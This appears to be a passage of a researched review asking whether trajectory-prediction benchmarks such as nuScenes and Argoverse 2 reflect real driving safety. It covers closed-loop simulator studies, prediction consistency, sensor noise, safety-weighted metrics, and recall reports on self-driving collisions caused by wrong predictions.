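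The designers of a simulator also have to choose how the other road users move. The simplest choice is to replay their recorded paths, but then an approaching car can't brake when the ego vehicle pulls out. The alternative is traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle. In the simulator nuPlan, reactive vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed mainly from its distance to the vehicle ahead.

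### Eight predictors and two planners

Bouzidi and colleagues trained AutoBot, Wayformer and MTR on pooled data from nuScenes, Argoverse 2, Waymo's dataset and Shifts. They also trained a smaller "Mini" version of each network, with 86% fewer parameters for MTR, 74% fewer for Wayformer and 50% fewer for AutoBot. For comparison, they added two simple extrapolations, a constant-velocity path and a set of six paths with different steering and acceleration, and an "oracle" that returns what the other road users really did.

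They connected each predictor to two planners:

- The single-path planner (MPCC) uses only the most probable path of each road user and frequently makes a new plan.
- The contingency planner (RBMPCC) prepares several plans for different predicted modes. All the plans must begin with the same moves, so the car can delay its choice until the other driver's intention is clearer.

Most nuPlan scenarios involve little interaction, so they selected 50 scenes of 15 seconds in which the ego vehicle and another road user came close to meeting. At each moment $t$, let $a_1(t)$ and $a_2(t)$ be the times they would need to reach the point where their paths cross, which is each one's distance from it divided by its current speed. The selection rule is

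$$\min_t \, \lvert a_1(t) - a_2(t) \rvert \le 3 \text{ seconds}$$

Two cars driving at 10 m/s, one 20 metres from the crossing point and the other 30 metres from it, would arrive one second apart, so the scene qualifies. The other road users replayed their recorded paths. Each drive got a nuPlan score from 0 to 1, which drops to 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. The minFDE in the table comes from the open-loop test on the four training datasets.

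| Predictor | Parameters | minFDE, 6 modes | Single-path planner: score | Collisions | Contingency planner: score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | – | 0 m | 0.746 | 12% | 0.881 | 2% |
| MTR | 65.2 million | 1.31 m | 0.697 | 12% | 0.818 | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 million | 1.40 m | 0.697 | 16% | 0.850 | 2% |
| Wayformer | 15.2 million | 1.07 m | 0.654 | 14% | 0.837 | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 million | 1.15 m | 0.693 | 10% | 0.836 | 4% |
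| AutoBot | 1.5 million | 1.27 m | 0.585 | 14% | 0.790 | 8% |
| AutoBot-Mini | 0.74 million | 3.20 m | 0.580 | 14% | 0.805 | 4% |
| Extrapolation | – | 5.37 m (one path), 2.60 m (six) | 0.697 | 18% | 0.748 | 4% |

The choice of planner affected the score more than the choice of network. Every predictor scored higher with the contingency planner, though the car also drove about 1 m/s slower on average. Extrapolation with the contingency planner scored 0.748, about the same as perfect foresight with the single-path planner (0.746). The single-path planner caused collisions in 6 of the 50 scenes even when given the exact future movements of all other road users, so better predictions could not have prevented them.

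With the contingency planner, the car drove better with any of the six networks than with extrapolation, and best with the oracle. Accuracy therefore matters, but driving quality held steady until the average error during the drive exceeded about 1.3 m. With the single-path planner, better average accuracy did not clearly improve driving. Bouzidi and colleagues describe extrapolation as the best predictor for that planner, but in their table it ties with both versions of MTR and has the highest collision rate.

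The smaller networks drove about as well as the larger ones, and MTR-Mini scored highest of all. Bouzidi and colleagues suspect that the larger versions overfit the benchmarks. Their open-loop results fit this explanation. MTR and Wayformer beat their small versions by 8 or 9 cm in minFDE on the datasets they were trained on, but each pair had the same minFDE on nuPlan recordings, which were not in the training data.

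The differences in driving are less certain. In a test with 50 scenes, one collision changes the collision rate by two percentage points. MTR-Mini's lead of 0.032 over MTR is less than two perfect scenes would add to the average score, and the tables give no margin of error. The results are good evidence that a network seven times as large didn't drive much better, but weak evidence that it drove worse.

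The replayed traffic is also a limit, because other road users could not respond to the ego vehicle. The oracle's forecasts were perfect only for this reason. Replaying gives every predictor the same traffic, which makes the comparison fair but removes much of the interaction that the selected scenes were meant to test.

### Forecasts that change from moment to moment

A benchmark typically asks for one forecast per scenario, while a moving car needs a new one several times a second. If the forecast for the approaching car switches between turning and going straight, the planner may repeatedly brake and accelerate. Bouzidi and colleagues measured this by comparing two consecutive forecasts of the same future moment. If $\hat{y}_{t}(T)$ is the position that the forecast made at step $t$ gives for a later step $T$, and $v_t$ is the road user's current speed, the inconsistency is

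$$TC = \frac{\lVert \hat{y}_{t}(T) - \hat{y}_{t+1}(T) \rVert}{v_t}$$

The average was about 1 for extrapolation, between 2.6 and 3.2 for the MTR and Wayformer networks, and 5.5 and 6.1 for the two AutoBots. The AutoBots also drove by far the worst with the single-path planner. Extrapolation's forecasts are crude but steady, which could explain why it did so well with that planner. The contingency planner was less sensitive because it already planned for several outcomes.

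AutoBot's unsteady forecasts may come from its poor probabilities, which also hurt its brier-minFDE on Argoverse 2. When two modes have similar probabilities, a tiny change can swap their order, and the single-path planner receives a different path. Of the three designs, AutoBot also gave the true path the lowest likelihood, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of unsteady forecasts from that of bad probabilities.

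An earlier study, *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023), found only a weak correlation between the consistency of predictions over time and driving quality for both of its planners. The difference between the studies may come from these planners, which controlled only the car's speed. One keeps nothing from one step to the next, so a changed prediction can't disrupt an existing plan. The other considers many possible futures at once.

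*Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Kim and Kong, 2026) gives indirect evidence that consistency improves driving. Kim and Kong trained a network with extra signals meant to make its output steadier. On 100 short routes in CARLA, the driving score rose by 28.0% and collisions per kilometre fell by 62.3%. But the network planned the car's own path instead of predicting other road users, and the extra signals also contained information about hazards and driving situations, which may have helped in other ways.

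*Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) proposes a consistency check for two road users whose paths interact. A model may change its forecast once about which way they will pass each other, but it fails if it then changes back. The paper shows the network AgentFormer failing this check on a nuScenes scene. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) reports steadier forecasts than RealMotion's on Argoverse 2. Researchers could easily score consistency on nuScenes, because many of its examples show the same car half a second apart. On Argoverse 2, they would have to run the model at extra moments within each scenario.

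### Traffic that reacts to the car

Tran and colleagues tested eight predictors in SUMMIT, a CARLA-based simulator in which other road users react to the ego vehicle. The predictors ranged from a constant-velocity model to the map-based networks HiVT and LaneGCN. The learned models were trained on data from the same simulator, so differences between real and simulated traffic can't explain the results.

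The simpler planner, RVO, uses a single predicted path per road user to avoid collisions. The more advanced one, DESPOT, accounts for uncertainty and other drivers' reactions. Tran and colleagues ran 50 scenarios for each predictor in each experiment. Their driving score combines safety, average speed and smoothness, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. They measured safety by how often the ego vehicle came within one metre of another road user, because collisions were rare with DESPOT.

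Tran and colleagues first compared the driving score with each model's average error on recorded data. If more accurate models drove better, the correlation would be strongly negative. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0 for RVO and +0.65 for DESPOT. The DESPOT result would mean that less accurate models drove better, a conclusion Tran and colleagues reject because it makes no practical sense.

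They then measured the same error during the simulated drives, and its implied correlations with driving quality became −0.77 for RVO and −0.51 for DESPOT. They think this is mainly because each predictor affects the traffic it then has to predict. If a forecast leads the ego vehicle to pull out, the approaching driver brakes, and the model has to predict a braking car that wasn't in the recording. They call the difference between the recorded and resulting traffic the "dynamics gap", and attribute to it 77% of the mismatch between error and driving quality for RVO and 70% for DESPOT.

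These percentages can't be added together because the effects overlap. Replacing the error of one path with the best of six also closed 70% of the mismatch for RVO. With only eight predictors, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual level, and the DESPOT correlation is weaker than that. Bad driving could also cause prediction errors, by getting the car into unusual situations that are harder to predict.

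The study still shows why error measured on a recording can be misleading. But its remedy, measuring the error during a drive, requires a simulator and a planner, and anyone who has both can measure the driving directly.

### The cost of a slow prediction

Tran and colleagues also varied how much time the DESPOT planner had for each decision. In the real-time setting, it had as long as it would in a real car. In two other settings, the simulated world ran 10 and 30 times slower, which gave the planner more time. The table shows the driving score for six of the eight predictors.

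| Predictor | Time per prediction | Real time | 10 times slower | 30 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 24 ms | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbour | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In real time, the car drove best with the two simplest methods. It drove better with the LSTM than with constant velocity only when the simulation ran 30 times slower. DESPOT needs several predictions for each decision, so even a delay of 24 milliseconds leaves it less time to compare possible actions. RVO needs only one prediction per step, and its results didn't change with the time limit.

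Current hardware is faster than the 2023 set-up, but current networks can be slower. MTR takes about three times as long per prediction as AutoBot, and even MTR-Mini took 37 milliseconds in tests by Bouzidi and colleagues, who expect larger differences on a production car's limited hardware. Neither nuScenes nor Argoverse 2 includes computing time in its main score.

### Would perfect predictions help?

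Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, tested several planners with their usual forecasts, with perfect forecasts and with none. They used two sets of nuPlan scenarios. Val14 has 1,118 scenes of mostly ordinary driving, and interPlan has 80 difficult ones involving, for example, jaywalkers or lane changes in dense traffic. The table gives scores out of 100 in traffic that reacts to the car.

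| Planner | Scenes | Usual forecasts | Perfect forecasts | No forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | Val14 | 68.2 | 64.0 | 54.8 |
| DIPP | Val14 | 77.7 | 79.0 | 56.9 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | Val14 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 51.1 |
| DTPP | interPlan | 37.3 | 25.1 | 21.7 |
| DIPP | interPlan | 21.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | interPlan | 21.3 | 19.0 | 13.2 |

Removing the forecasts lowered every score in the table, but perfect forecasts barely raised scores on Val14 and lowered them for all three planners on interPlan. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that assumes other road users keep a constant velocity, scored 92.8 on Val14 with replayed traffic. It scored 93.8 with perfect forecasts and 41.1 with none.

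The learned planners had practised with imperfect forecasts, so they may have lost points on interPlan because perfect forecasts were unfamiliar input that they used badly. The gain from better prediction therefore depends on whether the planner can use it. The planner also needs good options to choose from. PDM-Closed's interPlan score rose from 41.9 to 63.7 when Distelzweig and colleagues added paths into neighbouring lanes, so that it considered 60 possible paths instead of 15. Its forecasts stayed as simple as before.

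These simulations may favour simple forecasts, because vehicles that follow the Intelligent Driver Model behave more predictably than human drivers. *nuPlan-R* (2025) uses more realistic reactive traffic and reports that rule-based planners lose the advantages they had in the original nuPlan.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, offer evidence that correct predictions help. They studied driving networks trained on Waymo data that have no separate prediction module, and used simple classifiers to read out each network's internal predictions of where other vehicles would go. When they corrected a wrong prediction inside the network, its planned path often became safer. They also found that in near-collisions the networks attended to the critical vehicle too late. The safer paths appeared in the plans they read out from the network, so they don't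 show that the car would crash less on a simulated drive.

### Does more training improve both?

The clearest challenge to the sceptical results comes from Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained networks of one design at many sizes on up to 447,000 hours of driving. As training used more computation, both the prediction error and the number of failures in closed-loop simulation fell steadily. Some road users in the simulation replayed recorded movements, while others could react.

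Baniodeh and colleagues cite Bouzidi and colleagues' study as one that found a mismatch between prediction accuracy and driving performance. They argue that such studies compared models that differ in many ways at once, including design, size and training objective. This is a fair criticism of comparing MTR with AutoBot, but it doesn't explain why MTR-Mini drove as well as MTR, since those two share a design.

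The amount of training data is a more likely explanation for that pair of results. Waymo's team increased the data along with the size of the network, while Bouzidi and colleagues trained the large and small versions on the same data. Perhaps a larger network improves both prediction and driving only when it has enough training examples.

The two studies also tested different things. Before the simulated drives, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly retrained their networks to plan the ego vehicle's own route, so no separate planner used the forecasts. The failures they counted included drives in which the vehicle made much more or much less progress than the human driver did. A network that closely imitates human driving will do well on both that test and displacement error, so the two measures are more likely to agree.

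### What researchers have tested on nuScenes and Argoverse 2

Some direct evidence from nuScenes concerns the car's own planned path. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports tests of the driving network VaVAM in a simulator that uses nuScenes scenes. The median distance between the planned path and the human driver's was 1.2 m in drives that ended in a collision and 2.0 m in drives that VaVAM completed. A different training method changed the paths of another network, UniAD, by only centimetres and slightly increased its average error, but raised its driving score by 9.5 points.

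Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for planners on other benchmarks. Across seven planners, the rank correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving score was −0.36, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few planners. For an open-loop score that also counts collisions, progress and leaving the road, the correlation was 0.90 across eight planners. This suggests that a fixed recording can be useful if the score measures the right things, though the evidence concerns planners, not predictors of other road users.

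On Argoverse 2, Wang (2026), in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, showed that two forecasts with identical scores can lead to different decisions. The experiment used a small network whose six modes each describe a whole scene. One mode might combine the ego vehicle going first with the other driver waiting, and another might combine the reverse. Wang then paired each of the ego vehicle's learned paths with each of the learned traffic scenes. A combination of path $i$ and traffic scene $j$ received the probability

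$$q_{ij} = \frac{p_i \, p_j}{L}$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the original mode probabilities and $L$ is the total probability of the learned modes. Each road user keeps the same possible paths with the same probabilities, so every score that grades road users separately stays the same. Only the link between what the ego vehicle does and what the others do disappears.

On 1,400 held-out scenarios, a planner chose a different manoeuvre in 3.0% of cases when it was given an altered forecast instead of the original. This rose to 8.1% when the planner gave more weight to the predicted futures that best matched the manoeuvre it was considering. In one example, it accelerated at 2 m/s² with the original forecast and 1 m/s² with the altered one, a difference of 17 metres after six seconds. The main Argoverse 2 score covers only one road user per scenario, so it can't measure these differences.

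The experiment could not establish which forecast led to better decisions, because recorded traffic doesn't react to the ego vehicle's choices and many of the tracks end early. Only 15 of the 1,400 scenarios had complete six-second futures for all the road users that Wang selected. Argoverse 2 also doesn't include the ego vehicle's intended destination, so Wang could compare manoeuvres only within each possible route.

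The centimetre differences between the top models on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard may matter little for driving, but this is still an inference. Bouzidi and colleagues' results support it, since Wayformer's minFDE was 24 cm lower than MTR's, yet the car drove slightly better with Wayformer under one planner and slightly worse under the other. But they didn't test leading models such as DeMo and SHARP, and they trained every network on pooled data. Their results therefore can't show whether nuScenes or Argoverse 2 scores better predict good driving.

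Researchers could test this by training several networks separately on each dataset and running each one with the same planners in the same nuPlan scenes. They could then check which benchmark's ranking of the networks better matches the ranking by driving score. With 50 scenes, a few collisions could change the result, so they would need several hundred interactive scenes and repeated training runs.

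## What do the two benchmarks leave out that matters for safety?

A self-driving car has to locate other road users before it can predict where they will go, and its sensors sometimes locate them wrongly. nuScenes and Argoverse 2 skip this step by giving models finished tracks. They also test predictions for few cyclists and motorcyclists, count an error the same whether or not it could cause a crash, and cover only the US and Singapore. Three self-driving companies have reported collisions in which their software wrongly predicted another vehicle's movement, and the two benchmarks probably would not have revealed those faults in advance.

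### Noisy sensors

Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, trained five networks on Argoverse 2, including DeMo and its successor DeMo++, and tested them after adding random errors to the recorded history. They used two kinds of error:

- Sensing noise affects objects that the ego vehicle can see. Its typical size is a thousandth of the distance, which is 3 cm for a car 30 metres away. The same number sets the error in speed (0.03 m/s) and in heading (0.03 radians, or 1.7 degrees).
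- V2X noise affects objects that the ego vehicle can't see. V2X, short for vehicle-to-everything, means radio messages from other vehicles or roadside equipment. A sender that is wrong about its own position passes on that mistake, so these errors are larger, typically up to 2 metres.

An object counted as visible if it was unobstructed and within 90 metres. Beyond 90 metres, the chance of detection fell, reaching zero at 140 metres. The table gives the results for DeMo++.

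| Noise | minFDE, 6 modes | Miss rate, 6 modes | Final error of the most probable path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 m | 0.12 | 3.70 m |
| Sensing only | 1.39 m | 0.16 | 4.20 m |
| Sensing and 0.5 m V2X | 1.88 m | 0.23 | 5.50 m |
| Sensing and 1 m V2X | 2.52 m | 0.28 | 6.90 m |
| Sensing and 2 m V2X | 3.40 m | 0.33 | 9.03 m |

Sensing noise raised DeMo++'s minFDE by 27 cm, while the gap between the first and hundredth entries on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard is under 15 cm. Salehi and colleagues still consider the networks fairly robust to this noise. The strongest noise increased the worst network's errors up to sixfold. High-ranked networks were somewhat more robust, and DeMo++ (8th) and QCNet (13th) kept their minFDE below 4 m. But Forecast-MAE (80th) did worse than SIMPL (134th).

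The V2X results depend on how Argo AI recorded its data. Salehi and colleagues say the Argoverse 2 tracks combine recordings from several vehicles, which would explain why some objects are 250 metres from the ego vehicle. Wilson and colleagues, who built the dataset, describe the tracks as "observed by the ego-vehicle". They don't mention merging recordings, and they say their lidar has a range of more than 200 metres, so one car could have seen nearly 250 metres. They also note that tracks can stop when an object moves out of range or behind something, which a second car's view would often prevent. Most likely, many cars recorded the dataset but only one recorded each scenario.

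If so, the ego vehicle saw the objects that the V2X test treats as hidden. The sensing-only row is then the closer guide to an ordinary self-driving car. It still assumes that the car knows the exact positions of hidden objects, though a car without radio messages would know nothing about them.

The V2X test may also be harsher than real radio data. It appears to add a new random error to every position, ten times per second, which turns a smooth path into a zigzag. Satellite positioning errors usually drift slowly, so a real track would be shifted to one side but keep its shape. In an earlier test by the same researchers, *Mind the Noise* (2026), the ego vehicle could see up to 200 metres. With 2 m of V2X noise, DeMo++'s minFDE was 3.29 m, only slightly better than the 3.40 m in the table. This suggests that blocked views caused more of the error than distance did.

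Salehi and colleagues tested two remedies on DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE: smoothing the target's input history with a Kalman filter, and retraining the network on noisy data. With 2 m of V2X noise, the filter left errors about 2.5 times as high as on clean data for DeMo++ and 4 times as high for Forecast-MAE, while the retrained networks' errors stayed within 1.2 times the clean-data level. With 5 m of noise, which was more than the retraining data contained, the retrained DeMo++ had a minFDE of about 1.5 m, compared with 3.0 m for the filtered version.

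The comparison favours retraining, because the networks were trained on the same artificial noise used in the test. The filter also assumed position errors of about 0.3 m, so it gave too much weight to measurements that were off by 2 m. Even so, these figures show that the architecture can handle noise. Most of the loss of accuracy came from training only on clean tracks.

### Missed vehicles on nuScenes

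Some researchers have used the nuScenes sensor recordings to test forecasting together with detection. *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection* (2022) calls it unrealistic to assume perfect detection and tracking. Its model, FutureDet, detects objects and predicts their possible futures from lidar data, and a modified detection score evaluates both together. Unlike minADE on finished tracks, detection scores penalise missed objects and false alarms.

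*Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding* (2022) instead gives a forecasting network the output of the CenterPoint detector. It measures the final error after three seconds only for vehicles that the detector found, with the detector set to find 60% or 80% of all vehicles. At 80%, one vehicle in five gets no forecast and doesn't affect the error, even if it is about to pull out. The error is therefore only meaningful alongside the detection rate.

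Hand-made labels aren't perfect training data either. *Training Trajectory Predictors Without Ground-Truth Data* (2025) found unnatural oscillations in labelled tracks and trained a predictor on tracks estimated from sensor data instead. This predictor had lower errors than one trained on the labels. The test covered 1.5 seconds of future movement on five KITTI sequences and one from nuScenes, so the result is only a hint that smooth input helps.

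### Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists

nuScenes scores only vehicles, so a model that can't predict pedestrians at all isn't penalized for it. Argoverse 2 scores five types of road user, but cars and buses made up 92% of the targets in its beta test. *CAMNet* (Grasselli, Porrello and Grazia, 2025) kept only the cars, buses and motorcycles from Argoverse 2 and found that about 98% of these were cars.

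Rare types of road user hardly affect the average. If motorcyclists make up 0.4% of targets, as in the beta test, doubling a model's minFDE for them from 1.2 m to 2.4 m raises its overall minFDE by half a centimetre. At the same proportions, the full test set of 25,000 scenarios would have about 100 motorcyclists and 220 cyclists as focal agents. A miss rate of 30% for 100 motorcyclists has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so even a separate score for them would only reveal large differences between models.

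The 2-metre threshold is also too loose for pedestrians. If a model predicts that a pedestrian will stay at the kerb and she steps 1.5 metres into the lane, Argoverse 2 counts the forecast as a hit. Wilson and colleagues' simple baseline missed only 17% of pedestrians by this rule, compared with 70% of cars. They left it to future work to design a metric that reflects how much small errors matter for pedestrians.

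Best-of-$K$ scores also don't show whether a forecast would make a car brake for something that doesn't happen. In April 2024, a test car from the robotaxi company Zoox braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it in Las Vegas, and a motorcyclist who was speeding up to overtake hit it from behind. Zoox reported a similar crash in San Francisco four days later. According to Claims Journal (2025), the two crashes injured the motorcyclists, and the US road safety regulator investigated 258 vehicles. A forecast that gives too much weight to an unlikely swerve could cause such braking. If one of six modes shows the cyclist swerving, another shows her riding straight on, and she rides straight on, minFDE scores only the second and doesn't penalize the false swerve.

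Benchmarks that start from finished tracks also cannot include failures that happen before prediction. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes one, in which a stopped car could lose track of a person lying right beside it and then drive off.

### Which errors could cause a crash?

Both benchmarks average the prediction errors for their targets, regardless of whether the ego vehicle will come near them. Argo AI's selection program for Argoverse 2 favoured road users who crossed the ego vehicle's route, but among the selected focal agents, an error for a car driving away counts as much as one for a car about to cross the ego vehicle's path.

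The simplest correction is a weighted average. If $e_i$ is the forecast error for road user $i$ and $w_i$ is its importance to the ego vehicle's decision, then

$$E_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight could depend on how soon the two paths cross, or on how much the planner's choice changes when the forecast for that road user moves slightly. Consider again the ego vehicle waiting to turn right out of a side street, with one car approaching and two driving away. Two invented models have these errors:

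| | Approaching car | First car driving away | Second car driving away | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |
| Model A | 3.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.4 m | 1.3 m | 2.5 m |
| Model B | 0.9 m | 1.8 m | 1.8 m | 1.5 m | 1.1 m |

Model A wins on the plain average because it is good at predicting cars that don't matter. The weighted average reverses the order.

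Weights don't distinguish between an error that makes the car wait needlessly and one that makes it pull out too soon. A second kind of metric does, by comparing plans instead of positions. Let $\pi(\hat{y})$ be the plan that the car chooses with the forecast $\hat{y}$, $\pi(y)$ the plan it would choose if it knew the true future $y$, and $C$ the cost of carrying out a plan in that future, with a very high cost for a collision. The harm done by the forecast is

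$$R = C(\pi(\hat{y}), y) - C(\pi(y), y)$$

A forecast error of 5 metres gives an $R$ of zero if the car's plan stays the same, while an error of 1 metre gives a large $R$ if it leads the car to pull out in front of someone.

Both metrics depend on a particular planner, so the ranking of predictors may change with another one. On recorded data, they also assume that other drivers would have done the same whatever the ego vehicle did. Both datasets would allow the ego vehicle's recorded route to be used as its plan, but this causes a subtler error. If the safety driver waited for an approaching car, the two paths never came close, and a weight based on the distance between them would treat that car as unimportant.

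*Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes evaluating predictors according to the driving scenario. Neither nuScenes nor Argoverse 2 has adopted a metric of this kind. Both could do so without new recordings, but this would require agreement on a planner.

### Rare events and other countries

Both datasets favour unusual scenes, but the papers that introduced them describe jaywalkers, sudden lane changes and ambulances, and no crashes.

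Researchers are starting to build tests for particular rare situations. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) generates encounters with emergency vehicles from seven scenario templates and scores 7,062 forecasts. It tests DeMo, five other predictors and simple baselines such as constant velocity over a five-second horizon. Each predictor gets the length of history it was trained on, which is five seconds for DeMo and three for some others, so differences in their scores partly reflect how much history they see. Argoverse 2 has no separate object type for emergency vehicles, so a model can't learn from its labels that drivers behave differently when an ambulance comes up behind them.

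Identifying which common situations a dataset contains is also hard. The 18 standard traffic situations on Mühlenstädt and Bause's list covered only 62% of the road users in 17,000 Argoverse 2 scenes and 2,050 CARLA scenes. The rest could be in ordinary traffic or in the unusual cases that a safety engineer would most want to find.

Argoverse 2 comes from a single country, and Grasselli and colleagues point out that it therefore represents one driving style and contains few roundabouts, which are much more common in Europe. Models trained on it did poorly on German roundabouts until researchers fine-tuned them.

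Collecting data elsewhere is difficult. Grasselli and colleagues built a dataset in Modena, Italy, from position messages that vehicles broadcast to 11 roadside receivers over about a month. About 98% of its 16,051 scenarios contain only one vehicle, because few cars send such messages yet. The small number of cars sending them also limits how soon radio messages could make up for what a car's sensors miss.

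### Four collisions that followed wrong predictions

US companies report safety defects in their vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which publishes the reports. In four reports about self-driving cars, the company describes a wrong or possibly wrong prediction of another vehicle's movement.

| Collision | Other vehicle | Prediction | What happened | Vehicles recalled |
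|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, June 2022 | Car speeding in a right-turn lane | Would turn right | Went straight on | 80 |
| Cruise, March 2023 | Articulated bus | Would keep moving | Braked | 300 |
| Waymo, December 2023 | Pickup on tow, at an angle | Not specified | Kept moving across part of the lane | 444 |
| Zoox, April 2025 | Car creeping out of a driveway | Would enter the lane | Stopped | 270 |

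The first case closely resembles the example of the car at the junction that may go straight or turn right. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) describes a Cruise car turning left while an oncoming car drove at about 40 mph in a right-turn and bus lane with a 25 mph limit. The software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked in the middle of the junction. The oncoming car went straight and hit the Cruise car's rear right side. The police considered the other driver most at fault.

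Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes a crash in San Francisco in which a city bus, made of two sections with a flexible joint, pulled out in front of a Cruise car. The rear section hid the front one. The software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow, so the car braked too late when the bus slowed. Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls* gives the speed of the impact as about 10 mph.

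In Phoenix, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup a few minutes apart, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. The tow truck drove on after the first collision, and then the second car hit the pickup. Nobody was hurt. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so when one car makes a mistake, others can repeat it within minutes.

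In the Zoox collision, a car edged out of a driveway in Las Vegas, and an empty robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted that the car would keep going. The car stopped, and the robotaxi braked hard but hit it. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the collision to an "inaccurately confident prediction" and limits the fault to speeds above 40 mph.

Another recall may involve a similar fault. Avride states in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that its cars may make wrong sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". This describes the cars' own movement, so it isn't clear evidence that they wrongly predicted another road user's movement.

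### Could either benchmark have revealed these faults?

The Zoox fault comes closest to something the benchmarks measure. If a model gives a 95% probability to the car driving out and 5% to it stopping, its brier-minFDE is at least 0.90 when the car stops, compared with 0.16 for a model that gives stopping 60% and predicts the position exactly. The error of the most likely mode would also reveal the mistake. minADE and minFDE wouldn't, because one of the six modes has the car stopping.

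Argoverse 2 probably has few focal agents that creep out of a driveway and then stop. Argo AI's program scored each road user's future path as well as its past one, so it was less likely to select such a car than one that drove out. A model trained on this selection may learn that drivers who edge forward usually keep going.

Neither benchmark takes the ego vehicle's speed into account. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop from 40 mph and 9 metres from 25 mph, not counting reaction time, so a wrong forecast that is harmless at 25 mph can cause a collision at 40 mph.

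The benchmarks are unlikely to test a case like Cruise's left turn because such events are so rare. Cruise reported one in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. At that rate, the expected number in the 25,000 Argoverse 2 test scenarios would be 0.2, even if every scenario showed a turn of this kind. The data format could represent such an event. Both datasets contain junctions with turning lanes, and the other car's past motion included a clue in its speed, since nobody can take a tight right turn at 40 mph without braking hard first.

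The towed pickup would be easy for a constant-velocity forecast, because it was moving steadily, but hard for a network that has learned that vehicles move in the direction they face. Waymo doesn't explain what its software got wrong, but this learned assumption is a plausible cause. Either dataset could contain such a vehicle without anyone noticing, because a 20-metre error in its forecast would raise the average minFDE over 25,000 scenarios by less than a millimetre. In nuScenes, a truck travelling backwards at traffic speed might also look like a labelling mistake, and nuTonomy's staff searched for vehicles labelled with the wrong heading to correct them.

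The bus fault is the least likely to appear in either benchmark. Argoverse 2 has buses, but it records each road user's position and heading without its size, so a model receives no information about a flexible joint. More importantly, the error came from the software's estimate of something its sensors could no longer detect, whereas every focal agent in Argoverse 2 is in view for all 11 seconds. A test for this fault would have to hide part of the bus and check whether the forecast still responded to the part that remained visible.

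A developer who already knew about these situations could write tests for all four. But an average over thousands of recorded scenarios is a poor way to discover them, because an error on one example in 25,000 barely changes the average.

### What companies and regulators use instead

NHTSA relies mainly on what happens on the road. Its Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Cruise reported both of its collisions the next day. When reports accumulate, the agency can open an investigation, as it did with Avride in May 2026 after 21 incidents in about five months. NHTSA acknowledged the resulting recall in August in *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026).

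Companies then reconstruct the incident. Zoox stopped all its driverless cars on the day of the Las Vegas collision. Two days later, it had found in simulation that the fault appeared only above 40 mph, and it resumed service on slower roads. It tested the new software in simulation and in cars with safety drivers, and a safety committee reviewed the case. This closed-loop testing examines the whole car in one situation at many speeds, which a benchmark with fixed recordings can't do.

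The published reports contain little that outsiders can check. Cruise states that neither collision would recur with its new software, but gives no test results. Its figure of one event in 123,560 left turns is more informative, but one event is not enough to estimate the true rate precisely. With 95% confidence, the rate could be between about one in 22,000 and one in 4.9 million.

Road testing alone can't show that a driverless car is safer than human drivers. Mühlenstädt and Bause cite an argument that this would take billions of kilometres of driving. The alternative is to break driving down into scenarios and show that the tests cover them. PEGASUS, a project on testing automated driving, describes the environment in six layers, from road geometry to weather, and derives scenarios for simulation, test tracks and road tests. Two standards also deal with coverage. ISO 21448 concerns hazards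 that arise when nothing in the car is broken, and UL 4600 concerns the safety of autonomous products.

Scenario testing depends on the simulator containing the right scenarios, and recorded datasets can help identify them. In Mühlenstädt and Bause's comparison, a car left its lane in front of another at a junction in 8.2% of the Argoverse 2 scenes and 0.3% of the CARLA scenes, so testing a car only in those CARLA scenes would barely cover this situation. Certain patterns of oncoming traffic at junctions appeared in 9.1% of the Argoverse 2 scenes and 2.6% of the CARLA scenes. Argoverse 2 is useful here as a record of what happens in traffic, regardless of how models score on it.

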